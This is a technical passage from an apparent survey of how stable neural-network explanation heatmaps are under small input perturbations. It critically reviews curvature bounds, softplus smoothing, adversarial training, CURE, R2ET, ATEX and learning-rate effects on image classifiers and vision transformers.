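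$$\|\phi(\tilde x)-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(\tilde x)-g(x)\|^2$$

where $g$ is the vector of all the network's outputs. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs where they were. The weight γ sets the balance.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" reports attacks on six explanation methods for VGG-16, a standard image network, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images for each method. Each attack altered an image so that its heatmap would match a target, usually the heatmap of another image. A picture of a dog could therefore get the heatmap of a cat picture. The altered images looked almost identical to the originals, and their heatmaps closely matched the targets. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures.

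This result shows that an explanation can change when the outputs do not. It does not show that a model with slowly changing scores is open to the same attack. The outputs only had to match at the two images, and the scores of an ordinary VGG-16 may change very quickly between them or nearby.

Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the attack to the curvature of the surface formed by all inputs with the same score. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so its direction changes quickly as an input moves along a sharply curved part and stays the same along a flat part.

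Two nearby inputs can have the same score but opposite gradients, even when the score never changes faster than the input does. For example, a model with two features could score each input by its distance from the origin. The points (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are 0.02 apart and both score 0.01, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) because they lie on opposite sides of a very small circular contour.

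To turn this picture into a bound, they divide the gradient by its length, which gives a direction $n(x)$, and replace the ReLU with a smooth function called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_b(z)=\frac1b\ln\left(1+e^{bz}\right)$$

For large $b$ it is almost identical to the ReLU, and for small $b$ it bends gradually. The proof has three steps.

1. The norm of the network's Hessian is at most $bC$, where $C$ depends only on the weights.
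2. The curvature of the equal-score surface is the Hessian along the surface divided by the length of the gradient. If the gradient is at least $c$ long, the curvature is at most $bC/c$.
3. Along a path on the surface, the direction of the gradient turns by at most the curvature times the length of the path.

For two points $p$ and $q$ on the same surface, this gives

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\le\frac{bC}{c}\,d(p,q)$$

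where $d(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. Dombrowski and colleagues draw the lesson that similar inputs can have very different explanations when the path between them is much longer than the straight line. But their own first step gives a better bound. It limits the Hessian everywhere, so the straight-line argument applies, and dividing two gradients by their lengths changes the distance between them by a factor of at most $1/c$. The theorem therefore also holds with the ordinary distance $\|p-q\|$ in place of $d(p,q)$, and a long path adds no danger of its own.

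The $c$ in the denominator matters more. Where the gradient is close to zero, a tiny change to the input can reverse its direction even if the curvature is low, and a heatmap rescaled to a fixed total will reverse too.

### Why ReLU networks are vulnerable and how softplus helps

The gradient of a ReLU network changes only at the kinks between its linear pieces, where the curvature is infinite. The Hessian is zero everywhere else, so measuring it at a single input misses the kinks.

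The kink in the ReLU makes the gradient of $\max(x_1,x_2)$, which equals $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, flip from (1, 0) at (0.80, 0.79) to (0, 1) at (0.79, 0.80). Replacing the ReLU with softplus at $b=100$ changes the gradients at these points to (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73). At $b=10$ they are (0.525, 0.475) and (0.475, 0.525), only 0.07 apart. The slope of softplus changes by at most $b/4$ per unit, so a smaller $b$ lowers the curvature.

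The 2020 paper's full bound on the Hessian of a fully connected network is $b/4$ times a sum of products of the layers' weight norms. For three layers, each with a weight norm of 10, and $b=10$, the bound is about 2.8 million. Halving all the weights reduces it to about 48,000. These bounds are much too large to guarantee anything about a real heatmap, but they shrink as the weights and $b$ do, which is why Dombrowski and colleagues expected smaller weights and smoother units to help.

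"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" (2019) used softplus only to compute the explanation and left the deployed ReLU network unchanged. On manipulated images, lowering $b$, which makes softplus smoother, brought back the original heatmap. Attackers who know about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but these attacks were much less successful. The method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 of each.

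However, the heatmap now describes a different network. In the $\max$ example with $b=10$, both inputs score 0.864 instead of 0.80. The error can also build up from layer to layer. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* that applying softplus $n$ times to zero gives $\ln(n+1)/b$. With $b=1$, the value that Dombrowski and colleagues found to work well, ten layers would turn 0 into 2.4, whereas ten ReLUs would leave it at 0. Real layers have weights between these steps, so the actual error may be larger or smaller. A user should check that the smoothed network still makes the same prediction.

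For a single ReLU unit, SmoothGrad can give the same slope as softplus. The slope of a ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its average over noise added to $z$ is the probability that $z$ plus the noise is positive. If the noise follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal) with a standard deviation of about $1.8/b$, this probability is exactly the slope of softplus at $z$. A smaller $b$ therefore corresponds to wider noise.

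Dombrowski and colleagues prove this for one-layer networks. They note that the result does not extend to deeper networks, although the heatmaps look similar there. Even for one layer, their proof assumes that independent logistic noise on many features adds up to logistic noise, which is only approximately true.

Softplus is less useful for a vision transformer. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) point out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that these networks already use smooth activation functions by default.

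### Why adversarial training tends to lower curvature

Adversarial training repeatedly looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the loss, the penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, and trains the network on the altered image. Its objective contains no explanation and no Hessian. It can still lower the curvature, because curvature helps the attacker. For a small change $r$, the loss is approximately

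$$\ell(x+r)\approx\ell(x)+g^\top r+\tfrac12\,r^\top H_\ell\, r$$

where $g$ and $H_\ell$ are the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. If $\nu$ is the greatest upward curvature in any direction, a change of length ε can raise the loss by at most $\|g\|\varepsilon+\tfrac12\nu\varepsilon^2$. Reducing the worst case therefore puts pressure on the slope and the curvature together.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, use the same approximation to find the smallest change that raises the loss by an amount $c$. Its length is at least

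$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

With a slope of 1 and $c=1$, the attacker needs a change of length 1 if the loss is linear, 0.5 if $\nu=4$ and 0.33 if $\nu=12$. The formula is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. The measured alignment between these two directions, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.43 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after training on adversarial examples. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also uses the link in this direction, and trains networks with low curvature to obtain larger certified distances for their labels.

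They took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN (photographed house numbers) and trained them on adversarial examples for 20 and 10 more passes, respectively. The curvature of the loss, averaged over 100 test images, fell strongly. They measured curvature by comparing gradients at points a finite distance apart, so that the measurement would include the effect of the ReLU's kinks.

After adversarial training, a one-step attack worked almost as well as a 20-step attack, which is further evidence that the gradient had become more stable. A one-step attack uses only the gradient at the original image, while a 20-step attack recomputes it after each step. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 38.0 percent under the one-step attack and 0.2 percent under the 20-step attack. After adversarial training, the figures were 61.0 and 56.9 percent. Recomputing the gradient hardly helped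 the attacker, as one would expect if the gradient barely changed during the attack.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether lowering curvature makes a model more robust. Their method, CURE, penalises the squared difference between the loss gradient at an image and at a nearby point, which in effect penalises an unstable gradient explanation of the loss. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 on a 0–255 scale, CURE raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 36.3 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.9 to 81.2 percent. They conclude that lower curvature causes the robustness and is not merely a by-product.

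Later measurements by Srinivas and colleagues cast some doubt on that conclusion. They divided the norm of the loss Hessian by the length of the loss gradient and called the result normalised curvature. This measure distinguishes networks that are more linear from those that only have a gentler slope. They trained the same architecture in several ways on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and attacked each network with image changes of length 0.2. All the networks classified 76 to 78 percent of the unaltered images correctly.

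| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 16.1% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 16.2% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 39.0% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 45.0% |

CURE more than halved the slope, and penalizing the slope alone made the labels almost as robust. Most of the robustness from CURE may therefore come from the gentler slope. Curvature still seems to contribute, since the network with both low curvature and a slope penalty did better than the one with only the penalty.

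The networks in the second and third rows are real counterparts of the linear classifier. They have about a quarter of the standard network's normalised curvature, close to the level that adversarial training reaches, yet their labels are nearly as fragile as the standard network's. Srinivas and colleagues say that low curvature is necessary for robustness, but their proof only gives an upper limit on how far the loss can move. The rippled function $0.5x+0.001\sin(1000x)$ is a counterexample, because it has a robust label and very high curvature.

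### Where the link can fail

Adversarial training would barely penalize that ripple. The lowest score within 0.1 of $x=1$ is about 0.45, and removing the ripple would change it by at most 0.001. Measuring curvature by comparing gradients 0.1 apart would also miss the problem. The slope can't change by more than 2 in total, so the measured curvature would be at most 20, although the true maximum is 1,000.

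Curvature that bends the loss downwards can also survive training against the worst case. Suppose that near some training images the loss is a constant plus $x_1-50x_2^2$. Its gradient is (1, 0) at the origin and (1, −1) at (0, 0.01), so a step of 0.01 turns the gradient by 45 degrees. But moving away from $x_2=0$ lowers the loss, so an attacker who wants to raise it keeps $x_2$ near 0. From either point, the highest loss within a distance of 0.1 is almost the same as it would be without the $-50x_2^2$ term, so training against that loss leaves the curvature in place.

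Moreover, these experiments measure the loss, while most heatmaps explain the score. With two classes, let $s$ be the score in favour of the correct class and $p$ the probability that the network gives that class. The Hessian of the loss is then

$$H_\ell=p(1-p)\,\nabla s\,\nabla s^\top-(1-p)\,H_s$$

The first term depends on the slope of the score, and only the second depends on its curvature $H_s$. In a ReLU network $H_s$ is zero away from the kinks, so the Hessian of the loss at a single image is just the first term. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier cuts that term to a quarter at the same $p$, although the gradient of the score was already perfectly stable.

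Normalised curvature does not fully solve this problem, because for a linear score it equals $p\|\nabla s\|$ and so also falls when the slope does. In experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the average Hessian norm by a factor of 12 relative to standard training, and normalised curvature by a factor of 4. The factor of 4 is the better estimate of how much more linear the network became, but part of it may still reflect a gentler slope.

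Another difficulty is that a low Hessian norm at an image may mean only that the network is confident about it, because both terms contain the factor $1-p$. Srinivas and colleagues found that the gradient and the Hessian of the loss were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature was nearly the same on both. They leave the reason open, but a likely one is that the network is more confident on the images it was trained on, so $1-p$ shrinks both the gradient and the Hessian there and cancels when one is divided by the other.

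## Whether robust training makes explanations stable

Adversarial training aims at stable labels, so any effect it has on heatmaps is a by-product. Yeh and colleagues found an early sign of such an effect when they compared a regular MNIST network with an adversarially trained one. Gradient-based explanations of the second network were less sensitive to small changes in the input. Later researchers made stable explanations an explicit goal of training. Most of them minimise a sum of the form

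$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\Omega(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $\Omega$ is a quantity that should be small when explanations are stable, and λ sets how much it counts. The choice of $\Omega$ determines which kinds of instability training can remove.

### Adding attributions to adversarial training

Adversarial training limits how far the loss can rise between an image $x$ and an altered copy $x'$, but not how the individual pixels contribute to the change. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) uses integrated gradients to measure those contributions. Take $x$ as the baseline, $x'$ as the input and the loss as the function to explain. The attribution $\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')$ is then feature $i$'s share of the change in the loss, and by completeness the shares add up to $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$. The training objective penalises their absolute values:

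$$\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i\left|\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')\right|$$

If we remove the absolute values and set λ = 1, the sum is $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$. The two $\ell(x)$ terms cancel and leave the largest value of $\ell(x')$, which is the objective of adversarial training.

The absolute values matter when contributions cancel. If one altered pixel raises the loss by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the loss stays the same and adversarial training has nothing to correct, but the penalty is 6. An attack that changes the heatmap but preserves the prediction can exploit this kind of cancellation.

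The two objectives are the same for a linear two-class classifier with the usual logistic loss, a limit on the change to each feature, and λ = 1. The worst change moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so the features' effects on the loss don't cancel. The extra penalty isn't needed in this case, because a linear model already has a constant gradient.

Searching for the worst $x'$ takes a lot of computation. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, put the search at 40 steps for each training image in every pass through the data.

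Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add Grad-CAM heatmaps to adversarial training. They find the altered image that most increases the classification loss, then penalise differences between the original and altered images in both class probabilities and heatmaps. A further term compares the heatmap with a mask of the region that the model ought to use. They include it because a stable heatmap can still point to a spurious feature, such as the background.

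This method, EGAT, compares heatmaps only at the image that most increases the loss. An attacker who wants to change the heatmap but keep the prediction would choose a different image, which the training may not have covered. The headline results, a 37 percent gain in accuracy under attack for 16 percent more training time, are not evidence of more stable heatmaps, because accuracy measures only predictions.

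### Limiting the slope or the curvature

Since curvature limits how fast a gradient explanation can change, a natural approach is to penalise the Hessian itself. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the Hessian has more than 22 billion entries, so Dombrowski and colleagues estimate its norm by comparing the gradient at $x$ with the gradient at a nearby point. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) penalises the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which measures the greatest curvature in any direction. This is close to the ideal target for a gradient explanation, but the penalty applies only at the training images. In their comparison, Chen and colleagues used the eigenvalue penalty only on tabular data because of the computation it requires.

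The low-curvature networks of Srinivas and colleagues limit curvature through the design of their layers. They use softplus units shifted down by $\ln 2/b$, so that an input of zero gives an output of zero and the error from smoothing doesn't build up from layer to layer. The network learns $b$ during training, with a penalty that favours smoother units.

In a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the score never changes faster than the input. This gives a stronger guarantee for SHAP values than the weight limits that Khan and colleagues used, because the constant $L$ is 1 for the whole network. It gives no guarantee for the gradient, since the earlier example $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is 1-Lipschitz and its gradient still flips.

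### Stabilising the gradient through the outputs

*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids second derivatives. Suppose that near some input the score depends on the features only through one weighted sum, $f(x)=\sigma(w^\top x)$, where σ is an increasing function. The gradient, $\sigma'(w^\top x)\,w$, is always a multiple of $w$, so a heatmap rescaled to a fixed total is identical at every input in the neighbourhood, even if the score rises steeply.

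Their method, ATEX, pushes an already trained network $f$ towards this form. For each training input $x$, it fine-tunes a new network $g$ as follows.

1. Compute the SmoothGrad explanation of $f$ at $x$.
2. Move $x$ a random distance along the direction of that explanation, and record the output of $f$ there.
3. From the new point, move a random distance at right angles to the explanation.
4. Train $g$ to give the recorded output at this last point, and to agree with $f$ at $x$ itself.

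If the output doesn't change when the input moves at right angles to the explanation, then the gradient has to point along the explanation.

This argument requires outputs that don't change at all, but training only makes the changes small. ATEX can therefore remove large ripples in the score. Like adversarial training, however, it would barely penalise a very fine ripple such as $0.001\sin(1000x_2)$, which still reverses the slope.

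On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, ATEX resisted attacks better than the softplus method of Dombrowski and colleagues. At the largest change tested, 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after an untargeted attack was 0.69 with ATEX and 0.54 with softplus. The overlap of the most important pixels was 0.70 with ATEX and 0.48 with softplus. ATEX also did better in every comparison on MNIST except the top-pixel overlap under the weakest targeted attack, where softplus scored 0.73 and ATEX 0.70.

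### Widening the gaps between features

A low Hessian norm is not enough to protect the ranking of features that are nearly tied, as *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* argues. R2ET therefore trains the network to minimise

$$\ell(x)-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}\left(\phi_i(x)-\phi_j(x)\right)+\lambda_2\,\|H(x)\|$$

where the features are numbered from the most to the least important. The middle term rewards a wide gap between each of the top $k$ features and each of the others, and the last term lowers the curvature. With $\lambda_1=0$, only the Hessian penalty remains. Nobody knows the correct ranking in advance, so the training protects whatever ranking the network had at the previous step.

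Chen and colleagues prove a sharper version of the earlier limit on how far an input can move before two features swap places. Let $H_i$ be the row of the Hessian that describes how the gradient of feature $i$ changes. Features $i$ and $j$ keep their order within a distance of

$$\frac{\phi_i(x)-\phi_j(x)}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x')-H_j(x')\|}$$

If the gap is 0.1 and the two rows never differ by more than 2, the order holds for any change smaller than 0.05. Doubling the gap at the same curvature doubles this limit. Doubling the network's whole output leaves the limit unchanged, because it doubles both the gap and the curvature.

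They trained networks on eight data sets and attacked the gradient explanations with a search that tried to push features out of the top $k$. The table gives the percentage of top features that remained in the top $k$ after the attack, for four of the data sets. Adult contains records of people's income, and ADHD contains graphs of brain networks. On MNIST and ADHD, the networks compare pairs of inputs rather than classify single ones.

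| Training | Adult | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 47.6 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Adversarial training | 68.4 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| Hessian penalty only | 87.1 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Gap term only | 97.5 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
| R2ET (both terms) | 92.1 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

On the two image collections, the Hessian penalty accounts for almost all of the improvement. R2ET adds half a percentage point on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 its best variant reaches 78.0 percent, less than a point above the Hessian penalty. The combination has a clear advantage on the brain networks. On Adult, which has only 28 features, widening the gaps works better without the curvature term. On COMPAS, a reoffending data set with 16 features, plain softplus keeps 99.5 percent of the top features,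 more than any version of R2ET.

Adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on four of the eight data sets, but this was an unusual version that took little compute. It altered the inputs to disturb the ranking of the features, then trained the network only to classify the altered inputs correctly. We can therefore infer little about standard adversarial training from the result, but it does show that correct labels on such inputs don't guarantee a stable ranking.

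Chen and colleagues also measured how many steps an attacker needed to make the first pair of features swap on COMPAS. For a network trained with R2ET, this number had a correlation of 0.89 with the average gap around each input and only 0.06 with the Hessian norm, a measure of curvature. But the training had already penalised this network's curvature, so the comparison may understate how much curvature matters in an ordinary network.

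All of these networks were trained to stabilise the input gradient, and the benefit didn't always extend to other explanation methods. R2ET also made SmoothGrad and integrated gradients more stable on MNIST, but it made integrated gradients less stable on Adult. There, the ordinary network kept 71.8 percent of its top features under attack, while no version of R2ET kept more than 57.3 percent. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that R2ET and its variants were consistently the best for every explanation method they used.

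### How the learning rate can affect the input gradient

The methods above all add work to training. In a 2026 ICML paper, Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a larger learning rate can achieve much the same result without this extra work. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient of the loss on a few training examples and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces that loss. The learning rate η sets the length of each move.

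The argument starts with the minima in which SGD can settle. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction in the space of weights looks like $\tfrac12a\theta^2$, where θ is the distance from the minimum and $a$ is the curvature. The gradient is $a\theta$, so one step changes θ to $(1-\eta a)\theta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. A learning rate of 0.005 allows curvatures up to 400, but a rate of 0.5 allows curvatures only up to 4, so training with the larger rate has to end in a flatter minimum.

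That flatness concerns changes to the weights, but a network that is insensitive to its weights tends to be insensitive to its input as well. The reason is easiest to see in the first layer, which multiplies the input by a matrix of weights $W$. Write the score as $f=g(Wx)$ and let $u$ be the gradient of $g$. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is $W^\top u$, and its length is at most $\|W\|\,\|u\|$. The gradient with respect to the weights is $ux^\top$, and its length is exactly $\|u\|\,\|x\|$. So

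$$\|\nabla_x f\|\le\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|$$

Mehrpanah and colleagues use an existing theorem that extends this to all the layers. It replaces the fraction with a factor $c(x)$ that depends on the weights and the activations. Combined with a published result that SGD with a squared loss keeps the total curvature in the weights below $2/\eta$, it gives

$$\text{average squared slope}\ \le\ \frac{2}{\eta\,c(x)}$$

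They assume a constant learning rate, a network close to convergence, a twice-differentiable loss, and a $c(x)$ that doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. The main experiments don't meet several of these conditions because the learning rate decays, most of the networks use ReLU, and training stops once the loss reaches a threshold. A test on a small MNIST network supports the assumption about $c(x)$, which increased with the learning rate. In the same kind of network, the heatmaps became more stable long before convergence.

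The proof has two gaps. The first is that it compares only upper limits on curvature. If the limits are 400 for the network trained at the lower rate and 4 for the other, the first network could still have a curvature of 3. Mehrpanah and colleagues answer that the curvature closely follows $2/\eta$ in practice, at least as the learning rate becomes large.

The other gap is that the result limits the slope, although they present it as a limit on the input Hessian. They drop the part of the loss Hessian that contains the curvature of the scores because it vanishes when the network is confident. But with two classes, the part they keep vanishes at the same rate, since both contain the factor $1-p$. The part they keep also changes only the length of the loss gradient, not its direction, so it doesn't affect a heatmap rescaled to a fixed length.

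With more than two classes, a gentler slope can help directly. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the logarithm of the predicted class's probability rather than its score. If $z_k$ is the score of class $k$, $p_k$ its probability and $i$ the predicted class, the gradient they explain is

$$\sum_{k\ne i}p_k\left(\nabla z_i-\nabla z_k\right)$$

This gradient depends on which other classes are the main rivals. Even if every score is linear, the heatmap for "dog" can change as the strongest rival changes from "cat" to "wolf". The rivals' probabilities change more slowly when the scores have gentler slopes, so a larger learning rate could stabilise these heatmaps without making the scores any less curved. A heatmap of the "dog" score alone wouldn't benefit in this way.

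### What the larger learning rate achieved

The main experiments test two standard architectures, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They use a ten-step search on each of 500 images to find a small change that turns the heatmap as far as possible. The sensitivity is the distance between the heatmaps before and after the change, both rescaled to length 1, minus a small penalty for changing the log-probabilities. A value of 0 means the heatmap didn't change, 0.10 corresponds to a turn of about 6 degrees, and 0.61 to about 35 degrees.

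| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth units after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
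| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation is adversarial training applied to the weights, because it trains the network to do well even after the small change to them that harms performance most. ResNet-50 uses softplus as its smooth activation function, and the transformer uses GELU, which is similar.

On ResNet-50, the larger learning rate cut the sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy by six percentage points, with no extra computation per training step. The explicit penalty did about as well but made training roughly four times slower. It penalises the squared length of the input gradient, which is a slope, although Mehrpanah and colleagues call it curvature regularisation. Its success further suggests that a gentler slope accounts for much of the improvement on this measure.

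Replacing the ReLUs in the trained ResNet-50 with softplus made the heatmaps stable, with a sensitivity of 0.00, but it also reduced the network's accuracy to 10 percent, which is chance with ten classes.

The comparison favours the larger learning rate, which was 0.5, a hundred times the 0.005 used for every other method. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose the low rate because some of the other methods fail to train at higher ones. The larger rate also improved accuracy, so the low rate was probably a poor choice for this network. An engineer who already tunes the learning rate for accuracy may have much of the benefit, and would gain less than the drop from 0.61 to 0.10.

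Adversarial training was also unusually weak. On ResNet-50 it allowed changes of only 0.0001, at least 300 times less than the usual limit of 8 on a 255-level scale, so we can infer little from the sensitivity of 0.21 about adversarial training at its normal strength. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.001 and the smaller ResNet-18, adversarial training reduced the sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.18, while the larger learning rate reduced it only to 0.24. The explicit penalty raised it to about 0.57.

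Vision transformers normally use GELU, but the ones tested here, including the baseline, used ReLU unless labeled otherwise in the table. With GELU, the transformer reached a sensitivity of 0.07 at the small learning rate, the same as the ReLU version at the large one. The larger rate made the transformer much more accurate, but these figures don't establish that it would make a standard transformer's heatmaps more stable.

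The sensitivity scores also varied across images, with a standard deviation of 0.54 for the untreated ResNet-50 and 0.24 for the one with the larger learning rate, so some heatmaps were stable without any treatment and others remained unstable after it. The significance tests compare images rather than repeated training runs, so they don't show how much the result depends on the particular network that was trained.

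The search also does not ensure that the altered image keeps its label. Its penalty for changing the log-probabilities has a weight of only 0.0001, so a change of 10 in them adds a penalty of 0.001 on a scale that runs to 2. Some of the measured instability may come from images whose predicted label changed. If so, a network with more robust labels would score better even if its explanations were no more stable.

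The changes to the images were also very small. Their total length was at most 1 after the pixel values were standardised, or less than 0.003 standard deviations per value on average. For typical photographs, this is roughly fifty times less than Ghorbani and colleagues allowed. Even such a small change turned an ordinary network's heatmap by 35 degrees, but the experiment does not show how well a network trained with the larger learning rate would withstand a stronger attack.

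Explanation methods other than the plain gradient also benefited. On Imagenette, the larger learning rate lowered ResNet-50's sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.05 for Grad-CAM and from 0.10 to 0.05 for integrated gradients. On CIFAR-10, however, the sensitivity of integrated gradients rose slightly, from 0.11 to 0.14. Beyond some point, raising the rate further makes the heatmaps less stable again, and eventually training fails.

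### Why the gains often do not reach attention maps

Attention weights, the other common way to explain a vision transformer, need a separate analysis because they are not derivatives. A limit on the slope or curvature of the model's output therefore doesn't directly limit how much they can change. In each attention layer, every patch of the image collects information from the others, and the weights determine how much comes from each. A softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

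Mehrpanah and colleagues use entropy to measure how evenly the attention is spread. For weights $a_1,\dots,a_T$ it is

$$-\sum_j a_j\ln a_j$$

The entropy is zero when one patch gets all the attention and highest when all $T$ patches get the same amount. A minimum on a layer's entropy keeps its weights from becoming very uneven, which limits how far any attack can move them. With two patches and no minimum, the weights can go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the minimum keeps both weights between 0.4 and 0.6, the largest distance is 0.28.

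A larger learning rate tends to produce larger weights in the attention layers, which lowers the minimum entropy of the attention. The attention can then concentrate on a few patches, and an attack can change it more. So a change in training that stabilises the gradient can destabilise the attention map.

This argument covers only how much the entropy allows the attention map to change, and a small change to the image may not change the map that much. For example, a layer that always gives all its attention to the central patch has an entropy of zero, and its map never changes. The experiments have to show whether the extra room for change matters in practice.

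To test whether softmax is responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with kernel attention. Kernel attention passes the two sets of numbers that determine the weights through GELU and multiplies the results, without forcing the weights to add up to 1. The table gives the sensitivity of five kinds of attention map on Imagenette. Rollout and flow both trace attention back through all the layers.

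| Attention map | Softmax, small then larger rate | Kernel, small then larger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.47, 0.33 |
| Mean of all layers | 0.03, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12, 0.35 | 0.29, 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19, 0.40 | 0.17, 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.73, 1.01 |

With softmax, the larger learning rate improved none of the maps and nearly tripled the sensitivity of rollout. The explicit penalty had a similarly harmful effect. Both changes also lowered average entropy from 5.26 to about 5.03, as expected from the argument.

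With kernel attention, three of the five maps became more stable at the larger learning rate. But the final-layer map's sensitivity, 0.33, was still more than twice its value with softmax at either rate. Someone who only wants stable attention maps would do better to keep softmax and the small learning rate. Mehrpanah and colleagues use kernel attention to test their explanation and don't propose it as a remedy.

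Even as a test, it supports only part of the explanation, because the improvement appeared only with GELU. With ReLU, softplus and two other functions, the maps became less stable as attention grew more concentrated, as they did with softmax, even though the weights did not have to add up to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that removing this constraint is necessary but not sufficient.

Their own results cast doubt on the claim that a stable explanation requires a robust model. On Imagenette, adversarial training made four of the five softmax maps slightly more stable, reducing the final layer's sensitivity from 0.14 to 0.10. But it did this by keeping the attention almost perfectly even, which also makes a map less informative. On CIFAR-10, the larger learning rate reduced the sensitivity of the final-layer softmax map from 0.91 to 0.00, while the sensitivity of rollout rose from 0.70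 to 0.77. Whether the gains carry over to attention therefore depends on the data and on how the map combines the layers.

### Large data sets and pretrained models

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained every network from scratch on small data sets and left the full ImageNet collection, with its 1,000 classes, to future work. The number of classes may matter, since heatmaps of a log-probability can change when the main competing classes change. The amount of data may matter too. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, the larger rate barely changed the sensitivity of a small transformer's gradient (from 0.69 to 0.65), and the networks didn't converge reliably.

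Pretrained models are a more serious omission, because most people who need an explanation start from a network someone else trained. They use it as it is or fine-tune it, usually with a small learning rate to preserve what it has learned. None of these experiments tested whether fine-tuning at a larger rate would stabilise the heatmaps, or whether stability from the original training would survive fine-tuning at a small one. Kernel attention isn't an option for such a model, since its weights were learned with softmax.

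The theory doesn't fill this gap because it covers plain SGD, while developers usually train large transformers with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which set a separate step size for each weight. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that the link between the learning rate and the input curvature may not hold in that setting.

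## Robust models whose explanations are still unstable

The rippled function $0.5x+0.001\sin(1000x)$ proves that a model with a robust label can have an unstable gradient. Softmax attention maps gave a milder example, because some became less stable as training made the network's gradient more stable. To find out how far the two kinds of stability come apart in practice, researchers need trained networks whose predictions resist attack equally well but whose explanations don't. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, report many such networks. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who developed R2ET.)

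### Three networks with the same accuracy under attack

Chen and colleagues start from adversarial training and add one term to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\|\phi(x+\zeta)-\phi(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is usually the gradient multiplied by the input, and ζ is random noise. A positive λ penalises heatmaps that change under noise, and a negative λ rewards them. The loss term that preserves the labels stays the same.

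Like Dombrowski and colleagues, they then search for a small change δ that makes the heatmap of an image $x$ resemble that of a target image $t$. The attack loss is the remaining difference:

$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(t)\|_2^2$$

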